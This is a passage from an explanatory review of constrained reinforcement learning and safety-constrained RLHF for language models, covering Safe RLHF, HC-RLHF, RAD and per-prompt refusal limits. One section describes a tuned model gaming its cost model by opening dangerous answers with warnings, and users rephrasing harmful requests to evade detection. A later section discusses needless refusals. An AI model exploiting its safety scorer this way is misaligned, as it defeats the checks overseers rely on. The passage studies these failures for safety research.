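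The algorithm adjusted a multiplier for each requirement during training. This worked for one requirement at a time, but with all five, the character learned to satisfy them and stopped making progress towards the goal. Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, that the character reach the goal in 99% of runs, and let its multiplier increase the weight of the main reward while the character was below that rate. The character then met every requirement and reached the goal. The approach also worked in a much larger world with four behavioural requirements, after up to 50 million steps of training.

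The multipliers also had to be kept from growing without limit. One test imposed an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, training had collapsed before the replacement. It remained stable when the multipliers were rescaled so that all the weights added up to 1.

The experiments make a good case that penalty weights are hard to guess when there are several requirements. They are weaker as a comparison between penalties and constraints. The penalised characters trained for 3 million steps each, while the characters with five constraints trained for 10 million, and the search over penalty weights was coarse, with only seven values for each. Multipliers alone also failed with five requirements. They succeeded after a constraint on reaching the goal was added, but the penalised characters had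 no equivalent. Adding that constraint also makes the distinction between objective and constraint less clear, since most of what the designer wanted from the objective became another requirement.

The thresholds limit average behaviour, with no δ or separate safety test. This hardly matters in a game, but a robot's designer would need to add a limit on each run. Indicators also require a way to detect the behaviour at every step. A game engine can always detect whether a character is in lava, but a hospital robot has no such signal for whether it is frightening a patient.

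Later work has changed the method little. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents indicator costs in much the same terms. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) is a theoretical study of how much data an algorithm needs to solve problems with several constraints. That question matters in medicine, where a patient supplies only one history a day. Roy and colleagues could not answer it with their experiments, because a game engine can generate as many millions of steps as training requires.

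## Language models: helpfulness as objective, harmfulness as constraint

A language model is also a policy, in which the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so a one-point lead means 73% and a three-point lead means 95%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

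### One score for an aim and a limit

People who only say which answer is better have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organised. The refusal is safer and the full answer is more helpful, but a single ranking has to put one of them first. The reward model learns from thousands of such rankings how much help makes up for how much harm. This learned trade-off works like a penalty weight λ, but its value was never explicitly chosen and can't be looked up.

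Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking. A model tuned on the single ranking became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model tuned on the separate rankings.

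### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. The workers also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The cost model learned from these labels to give harmful answers a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero.

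Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is impractical because the limit would apply to every answer a network could give. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average cost and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

They tuned Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, in three rounds, and trained a new cost model for each:

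| Round | Limit on average cost | Pairs the cost model ranked correctly | Answers it classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 74% | 96% |
| 2 | −3 | 76% | 85% |
| 3 | −3 | 74% | 86% |

Crowdworkers labelled as harmful 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts and 2.45% of the final model's. People also judged the final model more helpful. However, these figures measure the effect of the whole procedure. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training data, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

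Dai and colleagues isolated the effect of the multiplier better by comparing it with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in evaluations by GPT-4. A finer search over weights might have done better.

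### Adding a safety test

Safe RLHF steers the average cost towards a limit during training but doesn't certify the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds the Seldonian safety test. Thomas is one of its authors, and the method's name is HC-RLHF. It follows the same four steps as the basic Seldonian algorithm:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a reserved set. In one experiment these held 72,000 and 4,000 prompts.
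2. Train a candidate model for the highest reward, subject to a cautious version of the cost limit: average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ τ. Here τ is the threshold.
3. Let the candidate answer the reserved prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost with Student's t.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

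Testing a new language model is easier than testing a new policy for insulin doses. Researchers can run the model on old prompts instead of estimating its behaviour by reweighting the records of an earlier policy.

The factor K determines how cautious the second step is. It equals four times a margin for the small batch of answers in each training step, plus twice a margin for the safety test. With a δ of 0.1, batches of 128 answers and 4,000 reserved prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and τ is 0, the training target is an average cost of −5, although −0.2 would be enough to pass the test. HC-RLHF therefore trains under a much stricter limit than Safe RLHF with the same τ, and this may explain more of the difference between their results than the test does.

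The researchers applied HC-RLHF to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used the Alpaca instructions for the first stage and BeaverTails, a public data set with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, for the reward and cost models. To measure the failure rate, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training examples, a τ of 0 and a δ of 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on a large separate data set.

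This result is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it. A method that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. The test also never rejected a candidate, so the experiment doesn't show what the test adds to cautious training.

A further experiment varied the threshold, with one run per method at each value:

| τ | Safe RLHF met the limit | HC-RLHF met the limit |
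| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

This pattern would be expected if Safe RLHF targets the limit itself and HC-RLHF targets a value well below it. As the paper says, one run per cell can't establish a failure rate. The paper's pseudocode also mistakenly compares the bound on the average cost with 0 instead of τ, which matters for the lower thresholds. If followed literally with a τ of −12, it would certify only that the average cost is at most 0.

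### Where zero lies

A limit of 0.05 grade points has a meaning outside the algorithm, but a limit of −3 on a learned cost is meaningful only if something ties the cost scale to harm. Comparisons between answers can't do this alone, because the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' costs. Adding 5 to every cost leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So does adding 5 to the costs of all answers to one prompt and subtracting 5 for another, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. Whether a language model meets a limit on its average cost can therefore depend on which of these equivalent scales training happened to produce.

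Dai and colleagues dealt with this by using the safety labels. They assigned a cost of 0 to an imagined answer on the boundary between safe and harmful, and trained the cost model to place labelled answers on the correct side. If the model were perfectly calibrated to the labels, a cost of 0 would mean an even chance that a worker calls the answer harmful, and a cost of −3 a chance of about 5%. People can judge costs expressed this way, but the model also has to fit the rankings, so its calibration is unlikely to be exact.

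HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons only, without safety labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes the extra training terms that use these labels as artificially inflating the costs of harmful answers and deflating those of harmless ones. Yet HC-RLHF still counts answers with a cost above 0 as harmful. Dai and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that predicting the safety labels allows the multiplier to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, and that without this ability their method reduces to a fixed penalty. The statistical guarantee of HC-RLHF holds on any cost scale, but when the scale is learned without labels, it is hard to say what a τ of 0 guarantees.

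A model with an average cost of zero isn't necessarily safe, even if zero is well placed as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that their starting model had an average cost of about 0, yet their cost model classified 45% of its answers as unsafe. Before any safety training, that model would already have roughly met the limit from the first round of Safe RLHF. A lower limit helps, but a model with a low average cost can still give a minority of very harmful answers.

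### What the guarantee does not cover

HC-RLHF's guarantee concerns the average cost score, not harm itself. If the cost model scores the returned model's answers 4 points too low on average, the correct average could be as high as τ + 4. The safety test can't detect this error because it uses the same cost model as training.

Errors in the cost model that hardly matter on the original data can become important after tuning. Suppose the cost model gives a low cost to any answer that opens with a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. If 1% of the original answers are like this, the error barely affects the measured accuracy. But training favours such answers because they are helpful and get a low cost, so they might make up 30% of the tuned model's answers to risky prompts. They would get low costs on the reserved prompts too, and the model would pass. Reserved data therefore don't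 protect against a model that exploits the scorer, though they do protect against one that fits the training prompts too closely.

The HC-RLHF paper describes this problem in an appendix for the reward model, whose score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. It doesn't discuss the same problem for the cost model, where the consequences for the guarantee are more serious. It acknowledges that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, but it leaves such changes to future work.

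One remedy is to have people label the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts and to limit the share they call harmful. If 2.45% of the answers are harmful, as in Dai and colleagues' final evaluation, about 1,300 labels would be enough to certify a limit of 3% with a δ of 0.1. The cost model could still guide training, and its errors would no longer go unnoticed, because they would make the candidate more likely to fail the test. The labels would also contain errors, since the workers agreed on safety only two thirds of the time, but the candidate could not have learned to exploit those errors during training.

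Researchers still often rely on learned scores. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm with the Safe RLHF project's unified cost model. In the 2023 Safe RLHF paper, this model ranked 70% of pairs correctly and classified 86% of answers correctly. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, that error could affect every study that uses it.

### Limits on the worst answers

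Most of the newer methods try to keep a good average from hiding harmful answers. RAD, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, sorts the harmfulness scores of the original model's answers and the tuned model's answers from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists rank by rank. It adds up the improvements, ignores the ranks where the tuned model is worse, and requires an average improvement of at least 10.

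Because the requirement ignores ranks that get worse, a model can pass even if some of its answers become far worse. Suppose every answer from the original model has a cost of 0, and the tuned model has a cost of −12 on 90% of answers and 50 on the rest. The average improvement is 10.8, so the tuned model passes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement guarantees a safer model only if no ranks get worse, and say that this condition is typically almost met by the end of training. A user can also give the highest costs more weight. The tuned model in this example would fail if all the weight were on the worst 10% of answers.

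Giving more weight to the worst cases helped in experiments on a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost model classified 93% of answers as safe under Safe RLHF, 92% under RAD with equal weights, and 97% under RAD with the weights that correspond to CVaR, the average over the worst cases. The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with answers judged by GPT-4o-mini. The CVaR version gave the less harmful answer in 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 25%, and the rest were ties. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

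*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative to constraining a model's worst answers, in which the training objective is to maximise their average reward. This removes the need for a threshold, but it means that no result counts as unacceptable.

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for another task can undo some of its safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how many of the model's answers get worse. They use 5,000 prompts with known safe answers, and allow the model's likelihood of giving the safe answer to fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the prompts. They report better results than earlier defences on three tasks in which half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

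The paper's main experiments depart less from averages than its title suggests. It is hard to train on a count of badly affected prompts, so the experiments use a smooth upper bound instead. With the chosen settings, this bound equals ten times the average fall in log-likelihood, with every improvement counted as zero. The 5% limit therefore becomes a limit of 0.005 on that average. This keeps the share of badly affected prompts below 5%, because a larger share would push the average over 0.005. The protection comes from setting the average limit very low and from not letting gains on some prompts offset losses on others.

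### A limit for every prompt

A limit on the share of failures does not account for how bad each failure is. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) make this objection in *Every Sample Counts* and set a separate limit for each prompt. The model's probability of refusing has a minimum for each harmful request and a maximum for each harmless one. The objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, which gives difficult prompts more weight than easy ones.

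They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters. A violation here is the amount by which a prompt exceeds its limit, and the table gives the average over the worst 5% of test prompts:

| Method | Violation on the worst 5% of prompts | Distance from the helpful model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on every prompt | 0.09 | 0.19 |

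Hounie and colleagues also tested whether a stricter average limit or a heavier penalty would have the same effect. In a separate task, ranking search results, both reduced moderate violations but left large ones almost unchanged.

The limits apply to the training prompts. Hounie and colleagues have no bound for new prompts, although the improvement carried over to their test data. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety. The model refused all the harmful prompts in one test set, but only 96% of its answers on another were harmless according to the Safe RLHF project's cost model.

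Other researchers have changed where the limit applies. Safe RLHF covers only conversations of one question and one answer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a constrained Markov decision process that continues indefinitely. It discounts later costs, so anyone using the method would have to make sure that harm late in a conversation still counts. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model that runs during training to meet the limits too, which matters most if the feedback comes from real users. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

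### The cost in helpfulness

A limit can only remove options, so one would expect it to make a model less helpful. The experiments often show the opposite. GPT-4o-mini compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts for each of two models:

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
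| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

HC-RLHF has the stricter limit on harmfulness, but its clearest advantage is in helpfulness. With so few prompts, its lead in harmlessness on either model alone is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness are positively correlated in language models, unlike speed and collision avoidance in a robot. In its experiments, a model trained only for reward reached an average reward of 2.78, and one trained with Safe RLHF reached 4.05. The reward-only model also gave less harmful answers than its starting model in 61% of comparisons, although its training used no cost model. Dai and colleagues hold that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict.

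Both can be right, depending on the prompts. An insulting answer to a question about homework is both unhelpful and harmful, while a refusal to explain how to make a weapon is unhelpful but safe. Where helpfulness and safety agree, the cost model acts as a second, imperfect measure of a good answer, so using it may also improve helpfulness. Even so, a limit can't raise the highest reward a model can reach. If a constrained model earns more reward than an unconstrained one, the unconstrained training probably stopped short of its best result. Hounie and colleagues' table has the same oddity, since a limit on every prompt is at least as strict as the same limit on the average.

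Strict limits did reduce helpfulness. The CVaR version of RAD won fewer reward comparisons against Safe RLHF, while several versions with less extreme weights did about as well as Safe RLHF. In Hounie and colleagues' experiment, refusing every harmful prompt lowered the model's score on ordinary instructions by 5% with separate limits and by 9% with a limit on the average.

### Reported rates and stated limits

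The methods differ in whether an outsider could make sense of their limits:

| Method | What it limits | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | Average cost score | 0, later −3 |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost score, with a δ of 0.1 | 0 to −12 |
| RAD | Improvement in cost scores over the original model | At least 10 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of prompts on which the safe answer becomes much less likely | 5% |
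| Hounie and colleagues | Probability of refusal for each prompt | A minimum if harmful, a maximum if harmless |

None of these is a limit on the share of answers that people would call harmful. Dai and colleagues measured the 2.45% rate afterwards, and their method would have returned the same model if the rate had been 5%. Similarly, a rate in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, describes one version, whereas a limit is also a commitment by the developer, provided that it specifies the prompts, the judge, the largest acceptable share, the allowed failure probability and what happens if the model fails.

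The prompts used to measure a model's rate of harmful answers can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose a model gives 100 million answers a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model answers 2.45% of those harmfully. That makes 2,450 harmful answers a day, which a developer could truthfully report as 2.45% of harmful requests or about 0.002% of all requests.

A limit on harm needs to be paired with a limit on needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything meets any limit on harm. If the same model refuses 1% of harmless requests, it refuses almost a million of them a day. Whether halving the 2,450 harmful answers would justify doubling those refusals depends on what the answers contain, which neither percentage measures.
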